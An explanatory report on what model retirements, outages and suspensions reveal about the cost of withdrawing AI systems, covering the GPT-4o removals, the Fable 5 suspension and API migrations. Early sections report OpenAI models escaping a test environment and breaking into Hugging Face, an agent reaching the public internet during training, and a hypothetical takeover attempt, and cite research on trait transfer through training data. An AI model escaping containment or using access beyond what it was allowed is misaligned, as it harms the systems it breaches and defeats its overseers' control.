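# Model deprecations and API outages as evidence of the cost of withdrawing AI

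## What can a retired model or an outage show about withdrawing AI?

A withdrawal is any loss of access to an AI model that people were using. Developers retire old versions when new ones arrive, servers fail, and governments occasionally order a model off the market. Each withdrawal leaves users worse off in some way. The withdrawals so far have been small, and most ended quickly or left users with a close substitute. They are still the most direct evidence available about the effects of a larger withdrawal, which a developer or government may one day have to consider.

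Suppose an AI system attempts a takeover by trying to seize control of computers, money or infrastructure against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and engineers stop it. Its sibling models, which share its base model, training recipe or developer, may have the same fault, but they are still answering requests from offices, hospitals and software companies. Somebody then has to decide whether to ground the models, which means taking the suspect model and its relatives out of service until investigators judge them safe. The danger of leaving them running is hard to estimate, and nobody knows how much harm withdrawing them would do.

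A milder version of this has already happened inside OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In July 2026 its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a second, unreleased model, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume. Its largest planned training runs were still on hold in mid-August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In September an agent in a single training run reached the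 public internet, and OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI writes that its summer measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gives no figure, and the cost fell on its own researchers, so this is weak evidence of what customers would lose.

The amount of harm that withdrawing an AI system would cause may decide whether anyone orders it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that leaders are more likely to authorise an emergency shutdown if they know that the harm will be manageable. He gives no data and is discussing measures as drastic as cutting networks and electricity, but his argument seems to apply at least as well to the gentler step of taking a model family out of service. Leaders who don't know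 how much harm to expect can also make the opposite mistake and switch off something that people cannot safely lose. Shutdown works as a safeguard only if it does not create a greater hazard, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this becomes harder to guarantee once essential services depend on the system. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes the design rule that a deployment must never create dependencies that block a safe rollback or emergency shutdown. Ordinary model retirements and outages are a rough test of whether today's customers could cope with such a rollback or shutdown.

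Researchers have not settled how likely sibling models are to share a fault. Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, across one set of 349 models, two models that were both wrong on a question gave the same wrong answer about 42% of the time. Agreement was roughly 7 percentage points higher when the two models shared a developer. For models that read images as well as text, *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports that errors correlated at 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families, where 1 would mean identical patterns of errors. A fault might also spread through training data. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), Gisler, He and Qiu instructed one model to love a certain animal and trained a second model on the first one's paraphrases of unrelated text. The second model's preference for that animal rose by up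 to 19 percentage points. The title of a later paper, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), attributes this kind of transfer to LoRA, a lightweight method of fine-tuning. If that is right, the transfer may matter less for how developers train their main models.

Wrong answers and a preference for owls are very different from a takeover attempt, though, and a result on actual misbehaviour suggests the opposite. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), an experiment in which AI agents did business by email, misconduct varied more than four times as much between versions within a family as between family averages. Some of the figures for single models rest on small samples. Taken at face value, the results mean that withdrawing a whole family would remove some models that behave well, so the case for doing it would depend even more on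 how much harm the withdrawal causes.

### Ways of reaching a model and ways of losing it

Most individuals use a chat app such as ChatGPT, where the provider decides which models appear in the menu. Companies more often connect their own software to a model through an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another, and name a particular model in each request. Many more people use tools that others have built on an API, such as a coding assistant or a customer-service desk, and may not know which model they depend on. Some firms buy access from a cloud reseller that sets its own schedule for retiring models. In *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, AWS promises to keep a model on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, for at least 12 months, and warns that its dates may differ from the developer's.

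Several of these routes can fail together. BTW Media reported that during an OpenAI incident in July 2026, the chat app, the API and the coding tools could all return errors in the same window, but cautioned that this did not prove they shared a physical component. The model people use can also change without any withdrawal. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes an API name, "chat-latest", that points to whatever model ChatGPT currently offers its paying users. Software that relies on that name gets a new model whenever OpenAI changes where it points, and OpenAI recommends a specific model family for production use instead.

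Deprecation is the notice that a model will be retired, and retirement is when it stops being available. According to *Model deprecations*, a page published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a deprecated model still works but is no longer recommended. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model and advises them to test the replacement in that time. After retirement, requests to the old model fail. OpenAI calls retirement "shutdown", and its *Deprecations* page says the notice period gives customers time to evaluate a replacement, test how their application behaves with it and migrate. Retirement need not be final. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists.

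An outage is an unplanned failure that the provider is trying to end, usually within hours. OpenAI reported that in one outage, its automated systems for allocating computing capacity took many servers out of use at once, and several models returned errors for about 30 minutes. It also reported that some business customers lost web search, the Codex coding tool and other features for over two hours on October 2, 2025. A suspension is deliberate and may be reversed, and a developer or a government can order one. The main example is the US directive that led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Grounding is a suspension that covers both a suspect model and related models.

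### What a withdrawal costs

For one user, the cost of losing a model for *D* days is

$$C = S + \sum_{t=1}^{D}\left(V_t^{\text{model}} - V_t^{\text{fallback}}\right)$$

*S* is the switching cost, the one-off work of moving to something else. This includes rewriting prompts, retesting software and learning a new tool. The bracket is the daily loss, which is the value of a day's work with the model minus the value of the same day's work with the best fallback. That fallback may be another model, older software or a person working unaided. Adding up *C* over all users gives only a first estimate of the total, because users affect one another. For example, a rival model is a worse fallback when everyone turns to it in the same week.

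Economists price power cuts in a similar way, using the value of lost load, which is the harm done by each unit of electricity that people wanted but did not get. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses it to estimate the cost of a scenario in which AI systems disrupt the grid. Leaving 5 to 15% of demand in the European Union and the United States unmet for three months would cost about $2.26 trillion, at the midpoint of the range. The amount of electricity not supplied can serve as a measure of the loss because most users have no substitute. AI users often do have one, so an estimate for AI has to subtract the value of what they use instead.

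The cost of losing a model depends on what its users can switch to. Suppose a translation firm produces work worth $1,000 a day with its usual model. It could produce $950 a day with a rival's model, after spending $2,000 on the move, or $300 a day by hand, with no switching cost. If the usual model disappears for 20 working days, the firm moves to the rival and loses $2,000 plus 20 times $50, or $3,000. A second firm is identical except that its clients' contracts forbid the use of any other model. It works by hand and loses 20 times $700, or $14,000, which is nearly five times as much.

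The first firm's best choice also depends on how long it expects to wait. For an absence of up to three days, working by hand is cheaper than paying $2,000 to move, so a one-day outage would cost it $700. Multiplying that by 20 gives a predicted loss of $14,000 from the longer withdrawal, but the actual loss is $3,000. Estimates based on short outages can therefore overstate the daily cost of long withdrawals. They can also understate it if work that people can postpone for an afternoon would be lost after a month.

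### Five features that separate the episodes

Past withdrawals differ in scope, notice, length, the quality of the fallback, and whether users expect the service back. Scope determines which fallbacks remain. If one model is withdrawn, users can switch to the same provider's other models; if a whole provider is, they can switch to its rivals; if all providers are, they have older software and their own skills. Notice lets users do the work of switching before they lose a day's output. A longer withdrawal means more days of loss, and the daily loss can shrink as people get better with a fallback or grow as postponed work piles up. Expectations matter because, as the translation firm illustrates, people who think a model will be back tomorrow do not rebuild their software around another.

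| Episode | Scope | Notice | Length | Fallback | Return expected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT, August 2025 | Several older models in one app | Little or none | Brief for the models that OpenAI restored | GPT-5, the successor | No |
| Forced API migrations, 2026 | Older models of one provider | About three to six months | Permanent | Newer models that the provider recommends | No |
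| Suspension of Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Two models of one provider | None | 19 days | Weaker models of the same provider | Yes, without a date |
| Outages | One provider, often many models | None | Minutes to hours | Waiting, a rival model or unaided work | Yes, soon |
| Italy's loss of ChatGPT, 2023 | One provider's app in one country | Little or none | About a month | Few rival chatbots, or unaided work | Uncertain |
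| Grounding after a takeover attempt (hypothetical) | A model family, perhaps more | Probably none | Unknown | Depends on scope | Uncertain |

Developers got much more notice of OpenAI's model shutdown than of the loss of access to Anthropic's Fable 5. *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, records that the company emailed developers to say it would shut down a set of older API models over the next three to six months, and named alternatives. Anthropic received the Fable 5 directive at 5:21 in the afternoon and announced the loss of access the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), adding that it was working to restore the service as soon as possible. A grounding would be more like the Fable 5 case, but developers can still prepare for one. A framework for correcting deployed models, summarised by the Montreal AI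 Ethics Institute, lists fallback systems for downstream users and notice to customers among the tasks of carrying out a withdrawal.

The episodes also differ in what users had left. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, observes that studies of Italy's ban compare having AI with not having it, whereas most users who lost Fable 5 moved to another strong model. A small loss from switching models would be no reason to expect a small loss from having no AI. No episode in the table removed every provider at once.

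### How researchers measure the loss

Comparing people who use a model with people who do not is a poor way to measure the model's value. Early users may already be more experienced. Hua notes that they may also give their hardest tasks to the strongest model, and hard tasks take longer and fail more often, so the strongest model can look like the least productive one. A natural experiment avoids these problems because an event outside users' control removes access for some people and not for others. According to *When AI Deceives* (2026), version updates and phased rollouts can serve as natural experiments in research on computer games. The withdrawal of an AI model can also serve as one, provided that users did not choose it. Developers who choose when to upgrade provide weaker evidence, and Hua treats that comparison as showing only an association.

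Researchers usually analyse such an event with difference-in-differences. Suppose that programmers who lose a model finish 50 tasks in the week before and 46 in the week after, a drop of four. Programmers who never used it go from 40 tasks to 39 over the same two weeks, perhaps because of a public holiday. The method subtracts the second change from the first and attributes the remaining drop of three tasks to the withdrawal. The two groups can differ at the start, but the method assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the withdrawal, which nobody can observe directly. Hua compares 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used only other models. As a partial check on the assumption, Hua tests whether the weeks before Fable 5 was released look like the weeks of its suspension, as they should, since nobody had the model in either period.

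This design misses any effect that hits both groups equally, which is a problem for studying a wide withdrawal. If a withdrawal slowed the whole economy, or if users of the withdrawn model overloaded another model's servers, the comparison group would suffer too and the estimate would be too small. If every provider went offline, there would be no comparison group.

Estimates come with a range, usually a 95% confidence interval. If the same study were repeated many times, the method used to compute the interval would produce ranges containing the true value about 95% of the time. If the estimated loss is three tasks a week and the interval runs from a loss of seven to a gain of one, the result is "not statistically significant" because the interval includes zero. The data are still compatible with a loss of seven tasks a week, so the result doesn't show that there was no effect. An official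 weighing a grounding should probably care more about that end of the range than about the estimate of three.

The loss from withdrawing a model can be estimated from output, complaints or stated value. Output, such as finished tasks or accepted changes to software, is countable and hard to exaggerate, but it can hold steady while people work longer hours or let quality slip, and it leaves out anyone who used the model for company or advice. Complaints capture some of these losses. When OpenAI removed its older models from ChatGPT, users' complaints led it to restore several of them, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. But complaints come from the people who mind most, and they do not show what share of all users those people make up. To measure stated value, researchers ask a sample of people how much money they would want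 to give up a service for, say, a month. The answers cover private benefits that no employer records, and they can be added up in dollars. But they are guesses about a situation that most respondents have never been in, and a person who has not yet tried the fallback may guess too high or too low.

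## What happened when OpenAI removed GPT-4o?

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice, in August 2025 with no notice and in February 2026 with 15 days' notice. Users protested both times, but only the first protest brought the model back. Some users described the loss as a bereavement, even though each time they could carry on in the same app with a newer model from the same company, which should have made this one of the least disruptive kinds of withdrawal.

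### Two removals, six months apart

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days after its release in May 2024, by Wu's count in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began retiring GPT-4o and at least seven other models from the app. An account lost the old models as soon as it received the new one, and old conversations reopened in GPT-5. Willison (2025), quoting OpenAI's release notes in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, points out that there was no deprecation period. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more* reports that only enterprise and education customers kept the old models, for 60 days. Companies could still reach GPT-4o through the API. An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that the change was for convenience, because users would no longer have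 to pick a model for each task.

OpenAI reversed its decision within about a day. On August 8 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that the company would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. The offer did not cover free users. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reports that the model was back in the menu for all paying users by August 12 and that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal.

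A fault in GPT-5 at launch may have caused part of the early anger. Altman explained in a post, reproduced in Willison (2025), that the software that chooses between versions of GPT-5 had broken for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Some of the first people to complain were therefore comparing GPT-4o with a replacement that wasn't working properly.

Subscribers who chose GPT-4o after its return did not always get it. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it might send some sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which model the user had selected. According to Wu, the head of ChatGPT confirmed later that month that the switch could happen in the middle of a chat, so people who valued GPT-4o for emotional conversations could lose access to it during those conversations.

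On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas to other models, and because they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It had since used their feedback to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and had added controls for how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. It also reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

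This time OpenAI kept to its plan. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until April 3 inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. In January OpenAI had said it was making no changes to the API "at this time", but four days after the retirement it removed "chatgpt-4o-latest", the API name for the version of the model that ChatGPT had used. Wu notes that the newest version still available dated from November 2024. Users willing to make the effort could therefore still reach GPT-4o, though perhaps not the version they were used to. OpenAI later gave ChatGPT users 90 days' notice before retiring at least one other model, o3.

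### What the protesters said they had lost

People protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English-language posts made with the hashtag on X between August 6 and 14, 2025. Two coders read every post and found relational attachment, such as treating the model as a companion or mourning it, in 402 posts (27%) and practical dependence in 192 (13%). Both appeared in 93 posts, leaving 309 that showed only attachment and 99 (6.7%) that showed only practical dependence.

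Probably fewer than 99 people had lost a tool for work, because Lai counts feeling validated or understood by the model as a form of practical dependence. Only 55 posts (3.7%) fell under productivity and automating tasks. But some users did lose a work tool. One person who used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business". On Reddit, Willison found a user who relied on it for long creative collaborations and complained that GPT-5 got in the way of that work.

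The posts also came from only 381 accounts, ten of which wrote 28% of them. Well over half of the posts fitted none of the study's ten categories, so the percentages show what people chose to mention in a short message and are a poor guide to what each person had lost.

Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, searched more broadly, using terms such as "4o" and "gpt4o" instead of the hashtag, but analysed only 150 posts from August 8 and 9. Attachment was the main theme of 58 of the 74 Japanese posts (78%) and 29 of the 76 English ones (38%). The odds of attachment being the main theme were nearly six times as high for Japanese posts (58 to 16) as for English ones (29 to 47), but with so few posts the ratio is uncertain (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 12.1).

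Only six of the 150 posts mainly compared the models' performance. But each post could go into only one category, and Naito put ambiguous posts in the category with the stronger emotional tone, which inflates the share for attachment. Naito attributes the gap between the languages to a Japanese emphasis on interdependence. That may be right, but people posting in the two languages could also differ in age, in how they used ChatGPT or in what they consider normal to write on X.

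For the longer run there is Wu, who gathered 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, did the sorting. The posts that gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o numbered 22,879, and each could count towards two reasons:

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
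|---|---|
| Trust or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its responses | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Help with work, study or daily life, and a shared history of collaboration | 11% |

Wu has so far checked the sorting of reasons on only 200 posts, with one human coder, and agreement was moderate to good. The ranking of the middle rows could easily change. The low figure for practical help is less likely to change, since the two smaller studies also suggest it is low.

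The practical disruption could have been substantial even if it was rarely mentioned in the protest, because people have little reason to post about it. Somebody who spent an afternoon rewriting prompts for GPT-5 and then got on with their job lost working time, but probably didn't join a campaign. Enterprise customers, who may have had the most elaborate workflows, kept the old models for two months. The studies show that attachment was the main theme of the protest, but they can't establish that losing it was also the main harm.

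Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Lai also found few stories of migration, and suggests that users saw their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o, so no other model could replace it. For these users the fallback was worth very little, however well it did on tests of ability. The posts are also a selected sample, since users who had happily moved to a rival chatbot would have had no reason to keep posting under #Keep4o.

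The way OpenAI removed the model seems to have caused some of the anger. Lai found language about rights in 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 14.9% of the others. Among the 31 posts with the most forceful wording, such as "forced" or "dictated", the share was 52%. Some of this difference may come from Lai's method, which lists "removed without consent" as an example of forceful wording and "consent" as an example of rights language, so the same phrase might count as both.

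Wu found that posting peaked around the February 2026 retirement, even though OpenAI had given notice, so surprise was probably not the main grievance. The comparison doesn't show that notice is useless, because by then the movement had had six months to organise and the removal was final. But it suggests that notice mainly helps people who are willing to use the time to switch.

### Had the newer models lost their empathy?

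Protesters often complained that the newer models were cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this claim with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. They ran each script five times per model, using GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini (a small GPT-5 model). An automated judge scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. Average empathy scores were 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. These differences were not statistically significant, since differences at least this large would occur about 11.5% of the time if the three models were equally empathetic.

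Two other scores did change. The average for recognising a crisis rose from 8.41 with GPT-4o to 9.20 with GPT-5-mini, while the average for avoiding harmful advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. The models differed most in a script about a 17-year-old who discloses self-harm, where GPT-4o's average for recognising a crisis dropped to 3.6 in the early turns and GPT-5-mini's never went below 7.8.

OpenAI had acknowledged, in a post that Willison quotes, that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Some users who badly missed the model may therefore have been safer without it, and counting complaints would leave out any such benefit.

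The empathy result is less reliable than the result on crises. The first author's company makes the automated judge, and no human rated the replies. Every average was close to 9 out of 10, which leaves little room for differences. Keeman and Keeman tested the models through the API, so their GPT-4o may not have been the version that ChatGPT used. They also did not test GPT-5.2, although most ChatGPT usage had moved to it by January 2026. A ten-turn script also cannot reproduce months of shared history.

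Keeman and Keeman suggest that users remember a model's most moving replies. GPT-4o's empathy scores varied more than GPT-5-mini's, so it may occasionally have produced an unusually moving reply. This is a guess, and o4-mini's scores varied even more without inspiring a comparable movement, which Keeman and Keeman explain by saying that few ordinary users talked to it. Even if the protesters were wrong about empathy in the clinical sense, they could still be right that they had lost something they valued.

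### How many people is 0.1%?

ChatGPT had around 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE, so the 0.1% that OpenAI said were still using GPT-4o would be about 700,000 people.

That estimate is rough because OpenAI does not specify which users it is counting. If it means 0.1% of the people who open ChatGPT on a given day, and half of weekly users open it each day, the figure is 350,000. Growth in users between August and January would raise both estimates. A few hundred thousand people a day seems a reasonable estimate.

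The percentage is low partly because most users could not choose GPT-4o at all. After August 2025 it was in the menu only for paying customers, whereas OpenAI appears to have divided by all users. The share among those who had the option is

$$\text{share of paying users} = \frac{0.1\%}{\text{fraction of users who pay}}$$

The share of paying users who chose GPT-4o each day was 2% if 5% of all users paid, and 5% if only 2% did. SiliconANGLE put the number of paying users at five million, which would imply a share of 14%. That is too high, because TechRadar's *OpenAI is pulling older ChatGPT models following GPT-5 launch* gives five million as the number using ChatGPT's paid business products, which doesn't include individual subscribers.

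OpenAI had also spent months moving people off GPT-4o. It made GPT-5 the default, reopened old chats in GPT-5, and from September redirected some of the emotional conversations that GPT-4o's admirers valued it for. The January count excluded anyone who had given up on GPT-4o by then. It therefore measures the demand that remained after OpenAI had steered people away for nearly six months, and should not be used to estimate how many people lost something in August 2025.

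A daily count also leaves out occasional users. If 700,000 people used GPT-4o each day and the average user chose it two days a week, about 2.5 million people would have used it each week. But some of the 700,000 may have left the model menu set to GPT-4o and hardly noticed the change in February.

By any of these estimates, the protesters were a small share of the people affected. The 6,270 accounts in Wu's collection are less than 1% of 700,000. Most people who still chose GPT-4o did not post under the hashtag, and nobody has asked them what they lost.

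### Serious harm to a few, or pressure from a few?

The backlash could be evidence of serious harm to a small group. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that OpenAI conceded part of this when Altman called it a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on in their workflows. The article also quotes a Reddit post, with 10,000 upvotes, from a user who credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. A loss like that would not show up in an average over hundreds of millions of users.

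However, none of the studies measured harm directly, whether as lost income, changes in mental health or what users would have paid to keep the model. A post that calls the removal traumatic might describe lasting distress or one very bad day, and Lai cautions that people write such posts for an audience and may heighten the emotion. The studies also didn't follow the same users long enough to see whether they got used to GPT-5.

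A less sympathetic reading is that a vocal minority can overturn a withdrawal. The August reversal took about a day and restored a model that OpenAI had just declared obsolete. OpenAI could do this easily because it was still running GPT-4o for its API customers and only had to put it back in the menu. In February 2026 campaigners were posting more than ever, but they lost. By then OpenAI had changed the replacement models to suit them and could point to GPT-4o's low usage. One success and one failure are limited evidence, but they suggest that such pressure works when reversal is easy and the developer has no strong reason to refuse.

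Both readings can be true. Removing GPT-4o probably did harm some users, though the extent is unknown, and they got the model back in August in large part because it was easy for OpenAI to restore it.

Naito worries about cases where a developer has a better reason to remove a model. Once many people are attached to it, safety changes and removals become politically and commercially difficult, so the developer may keep a flawed model running for longer than it should. In a November 2025 post that Wu cites, a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and said he hoped it would die soon. Other developers face this problem too. Five days before the GPT-5 launch, around 200 people attended a funeral in San Francisco for Anthropic's Claude 3 models, according to Platformer.

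Many GPT-4o users resent this account of them. In Wu's collection, 3,563 posts object to stigma, including portrayals of users as addicted or deluded. Some argue that they had paid for a tool and spent months learning to work with it before OpenAI took it away. That is plainly true for some people, although by Lai's numbers they wrote a minority of the posts. It also doesn't really answer Naito's concern, because a person whose business relies on a model has as much reason to fight its removal as a person who is fond of it.

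Naito recommends gradual rollouts and a short period in which the old and new models are both available, so that users can transfer their attachment. OpenAI provided something like this between August and February, but only because it had brought GPT-4o back. A developer that withdraws a model after a takeover attempt could not leave it running for another six months. Attached users would lose the model as abruptly as users lost GPT-4o in August 2025, perhaps along with the sibling models most like it.

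It is hard to predict from this episode how GPT-4o's defenders would react to a removal for safety reasons, because OpenAI justified the first removal by convenience and the second by low usage and better replacements. The closest test is the rerouting of sensitive conversations, which looks like a safety measure and was unpopular. In Wu's collection, 5,746 posts demanded an end to interventions in the model's behaviour, a category that includes the rerouting. But those users had seen nothing as alarming as an attempted takeover. Platformer argued that people deserve at least several months to phase out a model, unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm. If GPT-4o's defenders would accept the same exception, attachment would be less of an obstacle to withdrawing AI for safety reasons than the fight over #Keep4o suggests.

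## What does a forced change of model cost an organisation?

On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down two API versions of GPT-4o on January 14, 2027, giving the companies that use them more warning than ChatGPT's users got in August 2025. These companies have to move their software to another model by then, which takes engineering time even if the new model is better. The code change is usually small, but testing the new model and getting it approved can take much longer, and many organisations start late. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) estimates that 82% of migrations in open-source projects came after the old model's shutdown date.

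### The steps of a migration

Developers first have to find every place where their software calls the old model. In 94% of the migrations that Kim examined, developers had written the model's name directly into the source code, and in 26% they had to change it in three or more files. Anthropic lets customers export a record of their usage by model, and OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in a form that software can check. Both companies also email affected customers, but Kim notes that the email may go to a contractor who set up the account. Some developers learned of a retirement only when their requests began to fail. People who use these models through another company's tool can also have to make the change themselves. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of its automation service that any workflow calling Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after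 that date, and told them to choose a replacement.

The next step is to choose a new model. Verint, which sells customer-service software, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month, mostly to help call-centre staff answer questions. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company considered only models that had passed its internal checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability. Of the 11 models tested, two could not reliably produce the output format that the software required, three were not clearly more accurate than the old model, and one was too slow. Claude 4.5 Haiku, which Anthropic recommends as the replacement, was the most accurate of the remaining five, but it cost more and was unavailable in three of the four regions outside the United States that Verint needed to cover.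 Verint chose Qwen3-32B for most of the work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for requests that include files.

After a forced change of model, developers may have to rewrite their prompts, the written instructions that the software sends with each request. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happened at Tursio, whose search tool turns plain-English questions into database queries. Its prompts passed all of the company's tests on GPT-4-32k, but only 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and no longer filled in what the prompts had left out. For example, if a user asked how something had changed "over time", it might fail to sort the results by date. With new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test. Tursio also had to migrate twice, because OpenAI deprecated GPT-4.5-preview with three months' notice after the company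 had moved to it.

A failure rate of 2% can matter a lot in Tursio's product, because each query triggers an average of 33 calls to language models. If a new model mishandled 1% of calls, and the errors were independent, about 28% of queries would contain at least one bad call. Verint had an easier time, since its prompt for Claude 3 Haiku worked about as well on Nova 2 Lite as versions that its engineers or automatic tools had rewritten.

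A company that has fine-tuned a model, by training it further on the company's own examples, also loses that work when the model is withdrawn. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with their base model, so the customer has to repeat the training on a different one. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new training jobs on January 6, 2027, eight days before fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o stop working. Customers who miss the January 6 date will need another supplier or a different design.

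Search tools have a similar problem with embeddings, the lists of numbers a model computes to represent a document's meaning. Embeddings from different models are not comparable, so a company that changes its embedding model has to process every stored document again. *Deprecation notice* includes a correction that OpenAI was not retiring text-embedding-3-small, so that model's users did not have to reprocess their documents.

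Kim's figures give a rough idea of how programming work grows with the complexity of the product. Developers added a median of 6 lines of code for applications that only send prompts, 63 for those in which the model uses tools, 155 for those that search stored documents and 693 for fine-tuned ones. In a smaller, hand-checked sample, the medians for the three complex types ranged from 224 to 411. Lines of code don't measure the time spent on testing and on security or regulatory approval, which can be the longest part of the job.

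The last step is to watch for errors after the switch, and some are easy to miss. Kim's coders found silent failures in 14 of 180 genuine migrations (8%), where the software caught the error and carried on with an empty result, an apology or a made-up answer. For example, one app that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

### Why a better model can break a working product

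The software around a model often depends on details of its behaviour that have little to do with its capability. One example is temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's answers are. On Claude 4.7 and later models, Anthropic's API returns an error if a request sets temperature to anything but the default. A developer who switches to one of these models by changing only the model's name may therefore get errors instead of answers.

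A new model can also do worse on particular questions while improving on average. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 questions about advanced knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. They asked each model every question 50 times, because a model can get the same question right once and wrong the next time. They counted a question as reliably worse only if the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant. When they used this method on answers shuffled randomly between models, they found no false changes in at least 95% of trials.

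Average scores on all three tests rose from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, by 1.9 to 7.3 points. But the new model did reliably worse on 5% to 8.3% of questions. On the instruction test, it did reliably better on 34 of the 300 prompts and reliably worse on 25. If a company's product relied mostly on tasks like those 25, the upgrade would have made the product worse.

Much of the damage can come from changes in formatting. The move from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol lowered the instruction score by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points under marking that ignored small differences in format. A reader would probably not notice these differences, but a program that expects an exact format might stop working.

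Xu and Wu's percentages probably overstate how often results on ordinary tasks get worse. They deliberately avoided tests that the models nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong, and they left the prompts unchanged, as a developer would before starting to adapt them. Results on a simple task that both models nearly always get right have much less room to change.

It would help developers to know in advance which questions a new model will get wrong. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for warning signs in pairs of small open-weight models. Of 164 programming tasks, the old models solved between 43 and 125, depending on the pair, and the new models failed between 10 and 17 of those. No measure was the best predictor in every case. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, but comparing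 the two versions' probabilities for the same answer often helped on harder mathematics and code.

Sheng and Lu suggest sending risky questions back to the old model, which is impossible once the provider has retired it. Their measures also need access to a model's internal workings, which commercial APIs do not provide. Most companies therefore have to test the new model on their own tasks.

That testing is imperfect. Verint used another language model to grade answers, and on the company's own questions its best automatic grader accepted an estimated 37.5% of wrong answers (90% interval 19% to 58%). Three people judged 146 answers by hand so that Verint could correct for the grader's mistakes. The company can reuse those judgements in later comparisons on the same questions, so its next migration should be cheaper.

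### How much notice do providers give?

The main providers promise very different amounts of time:

| Provider | Notice it promises | Recent practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants and image models, as little as two weeks for previews | Six months for GPT-5, three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | 60 to 62 days for the four retirements it dated in 2026 |
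| Google | An "earliest" shutdown date for generally available models, at least two weeks for previews | Moved Gemini 2.0 Flash's shutdown from March 31 to June 1, 2026 |
| Microsoft | No deprecation period for some models, only a retirement date | Separate schedule for fine-tuned models |

The details for Google come from Kim, and those for Microsoft from its documentation for the OpenAI models it hosts. OpenAI's three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 looks shorter than its own policy allows, since neither seems to be a preview or a specialised variant. The policy lets OpenAI give less notice when safety or compliance requires it, but the company has not cited that reason here. Anthropic used to give longer notice for some models, including about six months for Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus in 2025.

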